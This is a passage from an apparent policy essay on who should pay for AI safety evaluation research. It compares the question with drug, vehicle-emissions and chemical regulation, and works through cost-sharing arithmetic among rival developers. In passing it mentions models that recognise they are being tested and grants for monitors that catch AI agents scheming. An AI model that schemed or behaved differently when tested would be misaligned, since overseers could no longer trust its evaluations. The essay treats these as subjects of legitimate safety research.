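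Drug user fees show that a fee can support better methods if the agreement provides for it. Past agreements set up pilot programmes on new trial designs and on using computer models in drug development, and the fees helped the FDA build specialised teams, for example in the analysis of safety data. But the industry has a say in which methods receive this support. Companies have more reason to ask for research that makes trials quicker or cheaper than for research that might reveal new dangers in drugs they already sell.

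A verifier that competes for clients has the same spillover problem as a developer. It could keep a better method secret and advertise that it has one, but developers might not want to hire the verifier most likely to find something wrong. California requires verifiers to summarise their methods, which will help others learn from them, though the law also lets verifiers redact trade secrets.

The FRONTIER Act would increase the demand for evaluation science without matching funding from its audit and registration fees. Its verifiers would judge whether a model's expected benefits outweighed its risk of catastrophe, considering the likelihood and size of both. Nobody can yet estimate these well for a frontier model. A verifier would have some reason to improve its methods, because it could lose its licence if they became obsolete, but its fees from a few developers might not cover the research.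 The registration fee would cover only the cost of keeping the register.

Insurers have the best built-in reason to pay for shared research. In another piece, the Institute for Law and AI compares such research to fire protection. A homeowner who makes a house more fire-resistant also protects the neighbours, but ignores that benefit when deciding how much to spend. An insurer that covers most of the street would save on claims from several houses.

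The same applies to the $40 million method for detecting whether a model has recognised a test. If it would reduce expected claims by $15 million for each developer, an insurer with one or two developers as customers would not pay for it, but an insurer with three would, because it would save $45 million. Insurers therefore have an incentive to fund the method only if the market is concentrated or they share the cost. In deciding whether to pay, no insurer would count harm for which courts could not hold its customers liable.

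Brundage and colleagues treat the research as a separate expense. They divide audits into four levels of assurance. The lowest matches the best current practice, which relies heavily on what the company says. At the highest, an auditor could rule out significant deception by the company. They consider the top two levels impossible today and call on governments, philanthropists and frontier developers to pay for the research that would make them feasible. Until somebody does that research, even a wealthy and fully independent auditor could not offer those levels.

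## When should taxpayers pay?

Public money makes sense for a safety question when the answer is worth more than the research costs, but developers would not pay for the research themselves. Let *C* be the cost of the research, *D* the answer's value to all developers together, and *S* its value to society as a whole, including the developers. A grant is then worthwhile if

*D* < *C* < *S*

If *D* exceeds *C*, the developers have enough reason to pay, though they may need help agreeing on how to split the cost. If *C* exceeds *S*, nobody should pay. In the earlier example, the four developers would not pay $80 million for a method worth $60 million to them, but a little over $20 million of public money could persuade them to pay the rest.

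For some questions *D* is negative because the developer would rather not know the answer, so a grant to that developer would achieve nothing. A public body would have to run the test itself, as the US government does with cars. Federal researchers crash cars with dummies inside, analyse the results and share them with the public, according to ABC News. But anyone can buy a car that is on sale, whereas outsiders can test an unreleased AI model only if the developer provides it. Without that access, public money is of little use for answering questions the developer would rather avoid.

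Some tests also depend on secrets that only governments hold, such as classified data on engineered pathogens. Public reviewers need their own experts no matter who pays for the tests, because staff who have never built a difficult test will struggle to spot the weak points in a developer's 186-page risk report.

### Framingham and the hormone trial

In 1948 the US government began a study of heart disease among thousands of residents of Framingham, Massachusetts. The study followed them for decades and helped establish high blood pressure and high cholesterol as warning signs. Drug makers could later use these measures as surrogate endpoints instead of waiting to count heart attacks. No single company could have kept that benefit to itself, and most would not have waited decades for it.

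An AI equivalent of the Framingham Heart Study would record many models' test scores and compare them with what the models later did in use. It would be harder to keep going, because doctors can measure blood pressure the same way for decades, while an AI benchmark may become too easy within a year. The researchers would have to keep adding new tests and work out how the new scores relate to the old ones.

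The Women's Health Initiative tested pills combining oestrogen and progestin, which many American women already took after menopause. The makers could keep selling the pills without a long trial, and a trial might show that the pills did harm. The National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute, a government research body, sponsored the trial instead. Researchers stopped it in 2002, after following the women for an average of 5.2 years, because the pills' risks outweighed their benefits. According to Fred Hutch (2014), a cancer research centre whose scientists helped lead the trial, the pills significantly raised the chances of cardiovascular disease, stroke and breast cancer. Use of the pills fell rapidly after the results came out.

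The trial cost $260 million in 2012 dollars. *Economic return from the Women's Health Initiative estrogen plus progestin clinical trial* (2014) estimates what the country got for that money by comparing the years 2003 to 2012 with a simulation in which women kept using the pills as they had before. In the real world there were:

- 4.3 million fewer users of combined hormone therapy
- 126,000 fewer cases of breast cancer
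- 76,000 fewer cases of cardiovascular disease
- 263,000 more fractures, since the hormones also protect bones

If a year of life in good health is worth $100,000, the trial's net return was $37.1 billion, or about $140 for every dollar spent on it. The plausible range for the net return was $23.1 billion to $51.2 billion.

The institute that sponsored the trial also funded this estimate, which leaves out indirect costs and anything that happened after 2012. Most of the women in the trial started hormones long after menopause, and *Menopausal Hormone Therapy and Cardiovascular Risk*, a 2026 review, notes that the risks may differ for women who start sooner. Some women who gave up the pills may therefore have lost more than they gained. The trial is also a famous success, so its return is weak evidence about the average public trial. Still, the trial would have paid for itself even if the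 estimated benefits were fifty times too high.

The same sum would fund CAISSI for 26 years at its present budget. A comparable AI question might be whether years of relying on chatbots weaken people's memory. The harm would be slow and hard to trace to one company, and a developer could expect few sales from a reassuring answer. The results would come too late to change the models studied but could still affect how developers design later ones.

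### Paying for research on children's medicines

The US government wants companies to study medicines in children, and it uses public money as a fallback if they don't. Doctors often give children drugs whose labels cover only adults. Under a 1997 law, a company that does the paediatric studies the FDA asks for can get six more months of protection from competitors. It gets this reward even if the drug doesn't work in children, so it has less reason to fear a bad result.

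Most companies accepted the offer. GAO's *Pediatric Drug Research*, a report by Congress's audit office, found that companies had agreed to 173 of 214 requests to study drugs still under patent. About 87% of the drugs that earned the reward then had their labels changed, often because the studies had found that children might have been exposed to ineffective drugs, wrong doses, or previously unknown side effects.

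The reward was usually worth far more than the research cost. The median cost of a company's paediatric trials was $36.4 million, according to a study in *JAMA Internal Medicine* (abstract reprinted by cancer.fr, 2017). Among the 48 drugs with enough financial information, the median net return was $176 million. The money came from patients and insurers, who had to wait longer for cheaper versions of the drugs. The study suggested that policymakers consider funding such trials directly.

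Congress had already provided for some direct funding in 2002. In the Senate debate, Senator Edward Kennedy said that if a company declined to study its patented drug in children, the drug would "nonetheless be studied". The FDA could refer these drugs to a non-profit foundation that supports the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research. By December 2005 the FDA had referred nine drugs, but GAO found that the foundation had not funded studies of any of them. Congress had not made sure that the foundation had the money to pay for the studies.

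The arrangement for off-patent drugs worked better. The US *Best Pharmaceuticals for Children Act* (2002) required the NIH to consult the FDA and paediatric researchers and publish an annual list of the drugs that most needed study. Kids v Cancer, an advocacy group, says that the NIH programme has received $25 million a year since 2002 and has led to 18 label changes. Over about 22 years of funding, that is roughly $30 million per label change.

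By comparison, the typical reward brought a company about $200 million before subtracting the cost of its trials. Public funding looks much cheaper, but the two programmes studied different drugs, and some label changes matter more than others. The NIH programme was also small, and inflation had cut the value of its budget by 44% by 2022, according to the same group, so many drugs may still need study.

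A separate law makes some paediatric studies compulsory, and it has produced more label changes than the reward. *Extemporaneous Formulations for Pediatric Patients*, a 2026 review, counts 768 products with new paediatric labelling between 2002 and 2019. The compulsory rule alone accounted for 63%, the reward alone for 21%, and the two together for 16%. This does not prove that compulsion works better, because the two laws cover different situations. Compulsion also does not guarantee a quick answer. Only 64 of 117 drugs with required studies due by the end of 2024 had gained paediatric information on their labels by then, according to *Pediatric studies and labeling additions required by the U.S. FDA*.

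Governments could copy parts of this system for AI. A public list of the most important unanswered questions would show researchers where to start, and a reward that did not depend on the result would reduce a developer's losses from bad findings. The difficulty would be the size of the reward, since six months without competition could be worth billions of dollars to a leading AI developer, far more than most evaluation research costs.

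### Which tests should the government develop and run?

Public money can pay for a government laboratory or for outside researchers. Two papers from Oxford suggest how to choose. *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) compared nine systems for checking companies, eight in the United States and one in the European Union, to see when government staff do the work themselves. Government involvement was greater where a few companies dominated the market and where four things were high: the possible harm to outsiders, uncertainty about the risks, the cost of checking a company's claims, and the sensitivity of the information.

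In aviation, for example, the public body helps to write the tests, collect the evidence and judge it. For devices that use radio frequencies, private auditors collect and judge the evidence, and the government checks the auditors. There are too many of these devices for officials to examine each one, and a faulty device usually does less harm than a faulty aeroplane.

The paper rates each industry from 1 (low) to 3 (high) on these and other factors and averages the ratings. It also estimates how many government staff AI would need to match each other industry's ratio of staff to industry size, using a US market for advanced AI of $25 billion.

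| Industry | Average rating | Government auditing staff | Staff scaled to the AI industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear cybersecurity | 2.66 | 40 | 1,250–2,000 |
| Aviation | 2.43 | 1,800 | 600–900 |
| Medical devices | 2.29 | 1,200 | 100–200 |
| Power grid cybersecurity | 1.86 | Under 30 | 250–400 |
| Financial securities | 1.50 | 30 | Under 30 |
| Radio frequency devices | 1.43 | Under 30 | Under 30 |
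| Advanced AI | 1.70–2.86 | No estimate | Hundreds, if the risks are high |

Stein and colleagues conclude that a country like the United States may need hundreds of people to audit AI. AVERI's budget is $460,000 per person. At that rate, 200 staff would cost $92 million a year, close to the $100 million that Obernolte proposed for CAISSI.

The estimate is rough. The nuclear figure comes from multiplying a team of 40 by at least 31, and an industry's size may not be a good measure of how much checking it needs. The paper also does not measure whether any of the nine systems works well. AI's rating ranges from slightly above that of financial securities to above that of nuclear cybersecurity, because nobody yet knows how dangerous the technology is. The tests are partly meant to find that out, so a government may have to hire many of the staff before it knows whether it needs them.

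Stein and colleagues propose that public bodies, or experts they appoint, test AI models for the most serious risks, especially when the tests need access to a model's inner workings. Private auditors could check a company's management and security, and run standard benchmarks that need only the model's answers. The government would oversee these auditors, and taxes and industry fees would together pay for the system.

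A test's developer need not be the organisation that runs it. *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?* (Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues, 2025) proposes choosing the developer in two steps. The first is to identify which organisations have the expertise, money, security clearances and access to models that the work requires. The second is to choose among them according to how fast they could develop the test, how independent they are, and whether somebody else could check that it works.

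They apply this to three cases:

- A test of whether a model gives detailed instructions for advanced biological weapons may require classified information and deep access to the model. A government institute should develop it.
- An uplift trial that uses only unclassified information needs biologists but no secrets. The government should pay several outside groups to develop such trials, and perhaps require AI companies to develop some too.
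- A test of whether criminals could use a model for hacking, based only on its answers, needs skills that exist both inside and outside government. The same mixture of grants and requirements would suit it.

Thurnherr and colleagues assume that uplift trials would be fairly cheap to develop because they involve no long technical process. But running a trial large enough to detect moderate uplift might cost up to $25 million, by the earlier estimate. If a grant covered only the design, a good trial could go unrun.

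Each way of funding the work has drawbacks. A government institute can keep secrets and stay independent of developers, but doing everything itself is expensive and does little to build outside expertise. Joint work with contractors brings in specialists but takes effort to coordinate. Grants allow more experiments and let several groups repeat each other's work, but they give the government less control over quality. AISI combines its own testing with grants.

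AI developers often have the most expertise and the best access to their own models, so they may be able to develop a test cheaply. Thurnherr and colleagues also mention the argument that developers should bear most of the cost because they gain most from advanced AI. But a developer that designs the test for its own model has a reason to make the test easy. A government could charge the developer for the test and have somebody else design it.

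### Subsidies, slow hiring and lost experts

Taxpayers may resent paying for research that helps some of the world's richest companies. The paediatric rewards let drug companies earn large revenues from publicly supported research. *Pediatric Exclusivity Revenues for Cancer Drugs* examined four drugs that received extra market protection after 12 trials in children. A publicly supported research network, the Children's Oncology Group, ran nine of the trials. The trials cost the manufacturers $156 million, and the protection brought them about $1.24 billion in revenue. Only one of the drugs gained approval for use in children.

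The trials may still have been useful, since doctors need to know when a drug does not help, but the companies did not need such a large reward to cover their costs. AI grants could avoid this problem by paying only for work that developers would not otherwise do, and by requiring recipients to publish their methods. Funders will sometimes misjudge what developers would otherwise do, because a developer can pretend it would never pay for research it already plans to do. Funding work on old or openly available models is safer, because outside researchers can do it without a developer's help or control.

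Governments can also be slow. Thurnherr and colleagues point out that agencies tend to avoid risk when they spend taxpayers' money, and that bureaucracy delays the hiring of specialists in new fields. A developer may release several models while an agency fills one post. Agencies could give grants to existing research groups, which already have staff, or, as Stein and colleagues suggest, keep a pool of accredited outside experts and agree on contract terms with them in advance. They would still need permanent staff who can judge the work.

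Good staff may then leave for AI companies, as Kratsios's remark about private salaries suggests. If a government tester joins a developer, the public loses some of what it paid for, though the developer's own safety work may improve. Higher pay would help, and so would publishing more of the work. AISI has released Inspect, a set of software tools for building and running evaluations, which other testers can keep using no matter who leaves the institute. Much of a tester's skill, such as knowing when a flawed test has caused a model's poor score, is harder to pass on.

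If a government institute were the only organisation able to test for some danger, a budget cut could stop that testing. Thurnherr and colleagues therefore want governments to help build a wider market of evaluators with several sources of money. They think it makes sense for governments to pay some of the evaluators' early costs for two to four years, and then concentrate on oversight. That plan depends on somebody else paying after the grants end. Developers may pay for tests of their own models, particularly if a law requires it, but research on the tests themselves would still get too little money because its benefits spill over to others.

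### Political pressure on CAISSI

A publicly funded tester may have to please politicians instead of developers. In the November Associated Press story that ABC News carried, two former government officials said CAISSI officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics worried that the White House might change or tone down CAISSI's findings to suit the technology industry.

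CAISI's leadership also kept changing. In April 2026 the government hired a director and fired him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months. By November the head of NIST, the centre's parent institute, was also CAISI's acting director. A director who can be fired so quickly may hesitate to publish a finding that the White House dislikes.

In June, Gizmodo relayed a *Wall Street Journal* report that the centre, then called CAISI, would probably keep testing models internally but might not be able to share the results with the public. In August, members of Congress began asking why it had stopped publishing its reports. That month, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reported that the White House was also keeping its framework for reviewing new models secret from everyone except participating companies. Organisations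 on both the left and the right later asked for the framework's release.

None of this shows that anyone has altered a CAISSI finding. The account of the new reporting line came from anonymous former officials, and the White House did not answer specific questions about it. Some people think being closer to the president could bring more attention and money to the centre, which has a small budget and no permanent director.

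The lack of publications is a more definite loss. Much of the case for public funding is that everyone can use the results, but nobody outside the government can use results it keeps secret. Some secrecy is necessary, because a full report on a model's hacking ability might help criminals. But CAISI could often publish its method and the share of planted faults it misses without revealing how to carry out an attack.

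Congress could protect the centre by giving its director a fixed term and limiting the reasons for dismissal, though a president might challenge those limits in court. Congress could also require the centre to publish its methods within a set time unless the centre gave a specific security reason for delay. Separate grants to universities and non-profits would prevent any single official from stopping all the research, and AISI's work provides a further check from outside the country.

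### When one country tests for others

Countries, like developers, are tempted to let others pay for research that all of them can use. Britain has a large testing budget anyway, perhaps because it values the influence and expertise that AISI brings, or because it thinks the risks to its own citizens are serious enough to justify the spending.

The developers' home government can also hinder another country's testing. On 24 September 2026, Politico's Sophia Cai and Joseph Bambridge reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with AISI until the US government had tested them. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reports that the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director and that a British official confirmed Politico's report to Bloomberg the next day.

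A senior US official told Politico that the government wanted to review the models first "because they're American companies" and to make sure that American systems were secure before partners got access. This makes some sense, because a new model may find weaknesses in software that American hospitals and banks use, and each additional organisation with access might leak the model. But Britain runs much of the same software, and its testers may notice dangers that American ones miss.

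Anthropic had withheld Mythos 5.1 from AISI. Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) reported on 9 September that this had raised fears in Britain that only Washington would review frontier models. Leading developers had let AISI test their models under voluntary arrangements, so British officials could not require access. Britain was paying for an institute that could lose access to the models it most needed to test.

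The Trump administration later withdrew its request, according to a *Telegraph* report described in *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), a Reuters story that The Straits Times carried on 12 October. Developers could again give AISI early access without going against the White House. The administration and the two companies did not immediately comment to Reuters. This administration or a later one could make the request again.

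Thurnherr and colleagues suggest that countries could specialise. Institutes in countries with leading developers would create the tests that need the deepest access to models, and might run the most critical ones for other countries. This would avoid paying for the same work several times, but it would also make the other countries depend on results they could not check. Britain would take a considerable risk if it relied on CAISI, the American centre, for this while CAISI published nothing. A treaty or long-term agreement could guarantee partners the methods and results, and let each of them repeat a sample of the tests.

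## How can rival developers share the cost of common methods and facilities?

Rival AI developers need many of the same tests, so it would be cheaper to develop each test once and split the cost. But they would first have to agree on who controls the work and how much each company pays. Car makers, drug companies and chemical firms have faced this problem and solved it in different ways.

### What developers can share

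Software for running tests is the easiest thing to share. AISI published its testing software, Inspect, in May 2024 under a licence that lets anyone use or change it for free. A researcher can write a test in Inspect once and run it on models from many developers, which saves work and makes the scores easier to compare. British taxpayers paid for Inspect, so developers did not have to negotiate how to split the cost. Inspect does not check whether a test is good, so research on what the tests measure is still needed.

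Question sets are harder to share, because a model may score well from memory if the questions and answers end up in its training data. Some questions are also themselves dangerous. The Frontier Model Forum's *Latest from the FMF* (June 2025) describes an example of each problem. The Virology Capabilities Test has 322 questions about practical difficulties in virus research, with original photographs and microscope images, and is available to companies' safety teams, regulators and academics. A second set, of about 1,000 prompts on bacterial threats, was awaiting a review of whether releasing it would spread harmful information. Six months later, the Forum still described it as forthcoming.

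A neutral host could keep a set of test questions secret and run it on every developer's model. The developers would share the cost without seeing the questions, but they would have to trust the host with access to their unreleased models.

Developers would save the most by sharing large human trials. Suppose four developers each want to know how much their own model helps novices in the laboratory, and each comparison needs 300 people with the model and 300 without. Four separate trials would need 2,400 people, but one trial with a shared comparison group would need 1,500. This would save about $37 million at the drug industry's rate of about $41,000 per participant, though that rate is probably too high for this work.

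All the groups being compared should take part at the same time. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* describes its 2025 results as a baseline for later studies, and MATS's *Active Site*, a page for prospective research fellows, mentions a new novice study in 2026. Comparing the 2026 group with AI to the 2025 group without it would be risky because the recruits may differ and the internet has changed.

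Developers may also object to a trial that ranks their models by how much each one helps a would-be attacker. The 2025 trial avoided this because participants could switch freely between companies' models. Attackers could also use a published ranking to choose a model, so an advisory board might have to keep that part of the results confidential.

Physical facilities are worth sharing when each user needs them only occasionally. The European Union's Testing and Experimentation Facilities, launched in 2023, are four networks of sites for AI in health care, farming, manufacturing and cities. The EU and its member states gave the four networks more than €220 million over five years, and small companies can test products such as robots there at reduced prices.

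Those sites test particular applications. Reviewers of frontier models would need other facilities, such as a laboratory for novice trials or a secure room where outside testers can use classified questions. Shared computing would help them less, because an unreleased model usually runs only on its developer's machines. Shared computing would be most useful for analysing results and studying models that anyone can download.

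### The AI Safety Fund

The main joint fund for this research began in October 2023, when Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI set up the AI Safety Fund with several philanthropic donors. Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund* gives the fund's size as "$10 million+", and its *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025) gives it as $12 million, which would run CAISSI for only 14 months. The fund awarded $4 million to 12 recipients in its first round and a little over $5.2 million to 11 in its second, an average of about $400,000 each across both rounds.

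The AI Safety Fund's second round of grants was slow. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*, the fund called for proposals in late 2024, received more than 100, and announced the winners in December 2025. Developers released several new models in the meantime.

The fund's clearest result so far is the Virology Capabilities Test, which SecureBio built with a grant. Hong and colleagues then used it as one of three benchmarks to choose models for the Active Site trial. Novices got much less help than many experts had expected from the models' high scores, so the trial, another shared method, helped show the limits of the test.

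The Meridian Institute, an outside body, ran the fund at first. Meridian announced in June 2025 that it was closing, and the Frontier Model Forum took over. The Forum's six board members are employees of Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, so developers now oversee grants for research into the risks of their own models.

The second-round grants do not look like timid choices, but they are weak evidence of what the Forum would choose to study, because the fund called for those proposals while Meridian was still in charge. Apollo Research received a grant to build monitors that catch AI agents scheming, and SecureBio received one to test whether agents can carry out tasks that could enable large-scale harm. The Forum plans to spend the remaining money on narrow projects aimed at urgent obstacles.

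### The Health Effects Institute

Car makers and their American regulator, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), have jointly funded research since 1980 without either side controlling it. Greenbaum (2022), in *Gaining Sponsor Support, While Maintaining Scientific Independence*, explains how this came about. A 1977 change to the Clean Air Act required vehicle makers to test how their emissions affected health. The companies and the EPA distrusted each other, and each side's research mainly defended its own position. The head of the EPA and the companies' chief executives then agreed to create the Health Effects Institute (HEI), a non-profit that Greenbaum later led.

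The EPA and the vehicle industry have typically each provided half of HEI's core funding. Both must agree on the members of its board, but the board then appoints two scientific committees without asking them:

- The Research Committee chooses studies through open competition.
- The Review Committee examines the results and publishes a commentary with each report.

Because HEI has two committees, the people who picked a study do not also judge whether it succeeded. Sponsors can comment on the priorities in the plan HEI writes every five years, but they have no part in selecting, supervising or reviewing studies. HEI publishes all results and takes no position on policy.

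Congress's audit office, the GAO, examined the institute after six years. *Air Quality Standards* (GAO, 1986) found that EPA and industry officials considered the institute's work credible and objective. Because 24 manufacturers shared the cost, the EPA got $2 of research for every federal dollar. The EPA rated at least 44% of the research highly relevant to current policy. But the institute had finished only four projects, and 49 were under way at an estimated cost of $15 million. The GAO thought that more open discussion between the institute and the EPA could lead to more projects that both considered relevant.

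HEI has published findings that its sponsors cannot have wanted. HEI says that one of its studies in the late 1980s found possible harm from carbon monoxide below the legal limit, and that this prompted car makers to develop better exhaust controls.

The Health Effects Institute (HEI) has recently come to rely more on industry to fund its main air pollution programme. Health Effects Institute (2025) shows that the EPA's grants for the programme fell from $4.3 million to $2.2 million in the year to June 2025, while industry contributions stayed at about $5.3 million, so industry's share of the two rose from 55% to 70%. The EPA remained a large customer because it also paid HEI $5.1 million for separate research on energy. But industry could now do more damage to the main programme by leaving.

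HEI's total income that year was $13.3 million, more than the AI Safety Fund has had in total. The developers could afford a similar institute for AI, but they lack one of the car makers' reasons to join. The 1977 law already required the car makers to do the research, so they only had to choose whether to do it together or alone.

### The Six Cities reanalysis

HEI's best-known project shows how outsiders can check research based on confidential data. In 1993 Dockery and colleagues' *An association between air pollution and mortality in six U.S. cities* reported on 8,111 adults followed for 14 to 16 years. After allowing for smoking and other risks, the death rate was 26% higher in the most polluted city than in the cleanest, with a plausible range of 8% to 47%. A study of about 552,000 people for the American Cancer Society found a 17% difference between the most and least polluted cities.

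The EPA relied partly on these two studies when it set new limits on fine particles in 1997. Industry representatives and members of Congress wanted outsiders to check the data, but the researchers had promised participants confidentiality. Harvard University and the American Cancer Society asked HEI to organise an independent reanalysis.

*Reanalysis of the Harvard Six Cities Study* (2000) describes how the Health Effects Institute (HEI) arranged the reanalysis. HEI appointed a panel of nine experts, none of whom had worked on either study. The panel invited applications, considered 13 teams, and recommended one led by Daniel Krewski of the University of Ottawa. An agreement signed in March 1998 gave the team the original data and required it to work in a secure computing facility, protect participants' identities, and return or dispose of the data afterwards. The original researchers answered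 questions and could publish comments, but did not take part in the analysis.

Krewski's team audited a sample of the records and repeated the original calculations. It got 28% for the Six Cities study, where the original figure was 26%, and 18% for the larger study, where the original was 17%. The team then tried many other statistical methods and still found a link between particles and deaths. The link was weaker when the team allowed for sulphur dioxide, another pollutant, and seemed stronger among people who had not finished high school. A separate panel reviewed the work before HEI published it in July 2000, more than three years after Harvard's request.

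AI developers hold similar data. Their records of how models behave in use could answer important safety questions, but they contain customers' private information and trade secrets. A procedure like HEI's would let a neutral body choose the analysts while the developer kept ownership of the records. The procedure would be far too slow for a decision about one model, but it suits disputes about methods, because the answers would still matter after the models had changed. One such dispute is whether a common way of monitoring AI agents catches enough bad behaviour.

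### A cheaper heart-safety test for drugs

Drug companies used to pay separately for very similar studies of heart safety. Some drugs lengthen the QT interval, which reflects the time the heart takes to recharge between beats. A longer interval can lead to a fatal rhythm disturbance. From 2005, an international guideline called E14 led companies to run a "thorough QT" study on many new drugs. Each study was a separate trial with several groups, including one that took a placebo and one that took a drug already known to lengthen the interval. Estimates of the cost have generally been in the low millions of dollars per drug.

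The FDA's Norman Stockbridge told Applied Clinical Trials (2016) that companies ran these studies late in development instead of adding the measurements to a trial they were already doing. The usual analysis also wasted information by using only the time point at which the QT interval looked worst.

A cheaper approach was to record heart traces in the first small human trials and work out how the QT interval changed with the amount of drug in the blood. A company that proved this worked would have saved its rivals money too, and regulators still had to accept the method. So drug companies ran a joint study with the FDA and the Cardiac Safety Research Consortium, a public-private partnership, in which volunteers took drugs with known effects on the heart. With only nine people on a drug and six on a placebo, the method could detect or rule out an effect of about 10 milliseconds, the size that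 concerns regulators, as long as the doses were high enough.

*Implications of the IQ-CSRC Prospective Study* (Darpo, Garnett and colleagues, July 2015) argued for revising E14. One version of the method it discussed came from iCardiac Technologies, which could expect more business if regulators accepted it. The revision followed on 10 December 2015, according to the document history in FDA's *E14/S7B Q&As (R1)*. Applied Clinical Trials' *An Alternative Path to TQT Studies* (2016) called it the most significant change since 2005. Stockbridge gave the FDA much of the credit for getting agreement on how to validate the new approach.

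The change has reduced the number of separate studies, but many companies still run them. *A Conceptual Translational Bench-to-Bedside Cardiac Safety Framework*, a 2026 review, reports that the number of thorough QT studies submitted to the FDA fell by 34% between 2016 and 2024, though a different mix of new drugs could explain part of the fall. It also cites a review of 110 requests to the European Medicines Agency for advice on QT testing. In most, the company asked to skip the study, and the agency endorsed 70% of these requests and another 9% with conditions. Common reasons for refusal were that the company had not tested high enough doses or had left gaps in its data.

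A shared method can also draw too much attention to whatever it measures. *FDA's insights*, a 2025 paper on this experience, mentions concerns that the focus on QT may have led companies to abandon promising drugs or overlook other kinds of harm.

AI developers could check their methods the way the drug companies did. The joint study began with drugs whose effects were known, so everyone could see whether the cheaper test gave the right answers. AI researchers would need a collection of models, some with known faults and some without them. Building this collection would be expensive for a single developer but cheap if a group split the cost.

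### Making later entrants repay the first company

Joint studies depend on companies agreeing to pay at the start. Two laws on chemicals also require later applicants to pay, which reduces the first applicant's disadvantage.

Under the US Federal Insecticide, Fungicide, and Rodenticide Act, a company that wants to sell a new pesticide must give the EPA studies of its safety. For ten years after approval, rivals generally cannot rely on those studies without permission. After that they can, but they must offer to pay if the company submitted the study within the past 15 years. The procedure has four steps:

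1. The newcomer cites the earlier studies and offers to pay for them.
2. The EPA can approve the newcomer's product without waiting for the two companies to agree on a price.
3. If they have not agreed within 90 days, either can start binding arbitration.
4. A newcomer that refuses to take part loses its approval, and an owner that refuses loses its right to payment.

The EPA originally set the payments, but disputes over them held up its other work, and in 1978 Congress gave the job to arbitrators. Some companies objected that this deprived them of a proper court, but the Supreme Court upheld the system in 1985. The law contains no formula for the payments. Newcomers usually want to pay a share of what the studies cost, while owners may also want a share of what the newcomer gains by reaching the market years sooner.

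The European Union's REACH regulation, which took effect in 2007, requires companies that sell the same chemical to register it jointly. Before doing new tests on vertebrate animals, a newcomer must ask for existing results, and the owner must share them. Both must make every effort to divide the costs in a "fair, transparent and non-discriminatory" way. If they cannot agree, the European Chemicals Agency can let the newcomer use the data, and the owner can claim its share of the cost in a national court. Data become free to later registrants 12 years after submission.

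Small companies complained that leading registrants charged high prices without explaining them. Since 2016, EU rules have required companies to itemise the costs they share, including administration, and to plan how they will reimburse one another when others join. A newcomer pays only for the data its registration requires. This helps small firms because the requirements rise with the amount of a chemical a company makes or imports.

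Both laws work because a company cannot sell its product without the evidence. An AI developer can usually release a model without citing anyone's research, so it has no reason to pay for a method it can read about for free. A repayment system for AI would need a similar legal requirement, or large customers and insurers that insisted on the evidence.

### Three ways to divide a $30 million study

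Suppose four developers will all use the results of a study that costs $30 million, and their annual revenues are $60 billion, $30 billion, $9 billion and $1 billion. They could split the bill equally or in proportion to revenue.

| Annual revenue | Equal split | Equal split as a share of revenue | Split by revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| $60 billion | $7.5 million | 0.0125% | $18 million |
| $30 billion | $7.5 million | 0.025% | $9 million |
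| $9 billion | $7.5 million | 0.083% | $2.7 million |
| $1 billion | $7.5 million | 0.75% | $0.3 million |

If developers split the cost equally, the smallest pays 60 times as large a share of its revenue as the largest does. Each pays 0.03% of its revenue if they split the cost in proportion to revenue instead.

But a split by revenue may fail if developers can refuse to join. Suppose the study, like the method for detecting whether a model has recognised a test, is worth $15 million to each of them. The largest developer would refuse to pay its $18 million share. If it left, the second-largest would owe $22.5 million and would leave too, and the other two could not cover the cost. Capping any developer's share at $14 million would solve this, because the others would then pay $12 million, $3.6 million and $0.4 million, and all four would pay less than the study is worth to them.

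The third method is repayment by later entrants. The first developer pays the whole $30 million. When a second joins, it pays the first $15 million, so each has spent $15 million. With three developers, the net cost falls to $10 million each, and with four, to $7.5 million.

The final shares are equal, but the first developer has had its money tied up for longer. If the others join one, two and three years later, and the developers' cost of capital is 10% a year, the first developer's net cost in today's money is about $10.4 million and the last developer's is $5.6 million. Adding 10% annual interest to the repayments would remove the advantage of joining later.

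Waiting also lets a developer see whether the study works before paying for it. Nobody will repay the first developer if the study fails. If the chance of failure is 50%, the first developer's expected cost, ignoring interest, is $18.75 million, compared with $3.75 million for each of the others. To equalise the expected costs, each later developer would have to pay $15 million after a success, twice its ordinary share. Pesticide companies that ask for more than a share of the cost therefore have a reasonable argument when the research was risky. But newcomers registering pesticides with the EPA can reply that most of the required safety studies are routine.

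Developers with no model close to release have the strongest incentive to wait. A leading developer might pay first if it needed the study to release its model, since a few months of extra sales could be worth much more than $30 million. If no release depends on the study, all four might wait indefinitely. An agreement to pay before the results are known would prevent that, as would a public loan that the developers repaid as they joined.

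If developers repaid in equal shares, the smallest would still owe 0.75% of its annual revenue. The regulator could instead set each developer's share according to its revenue, with a cap, but it would have to decide which revenue to count. Google's includes a huge advertising business, while a new developer may spend billions on training before it has many customers. Basing shares on what each developer spends on AI computing, as in a variant of Koivula and Tlaie's pooled fund, would avoid that problem, though such spending is harder to verify than revenue in published accounts.

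### Open-weight and academic developers

Developers that give their models away may earn little from them, even if millions of people use them, so they would pay almost nothing if costs were split by revenue. Other companies could earn large sums by running the same models for customers. One solution would be to charge those companies too, once their income from AI passed a threshold.

Equal repayment could ruin a university group. If releasing a model made the group liable for a quarter of the $30 million study, it would owe $7.5 million for a model that might earn nothing. The group could avoid the bill by not releasing the model, but then other researchers couldn't study it freely. Exempting small academic models would cost the other developers very little. For a more dangerous model, public money could cover the group's share so that the safety requirement still applied.

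Under US pesticide law, a company that buys an approved ingredient from another company and mixes it into its own product generally does not have to supply or pay for the ingredient's safety data again. Under a similar rule for AI, a business that fine-tuned an open model would not have to pay for studies of the original, but it would have to test whatever it had changed.

Academics also need access to the methods. They find faults in tests that developers have reason to like, and few could pay even a small share of the cost. HEI makes its reports free to everyone. A private club of developers could collect fees more easily, but outsiders could not check its methods.

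### Competition law and weak common methods

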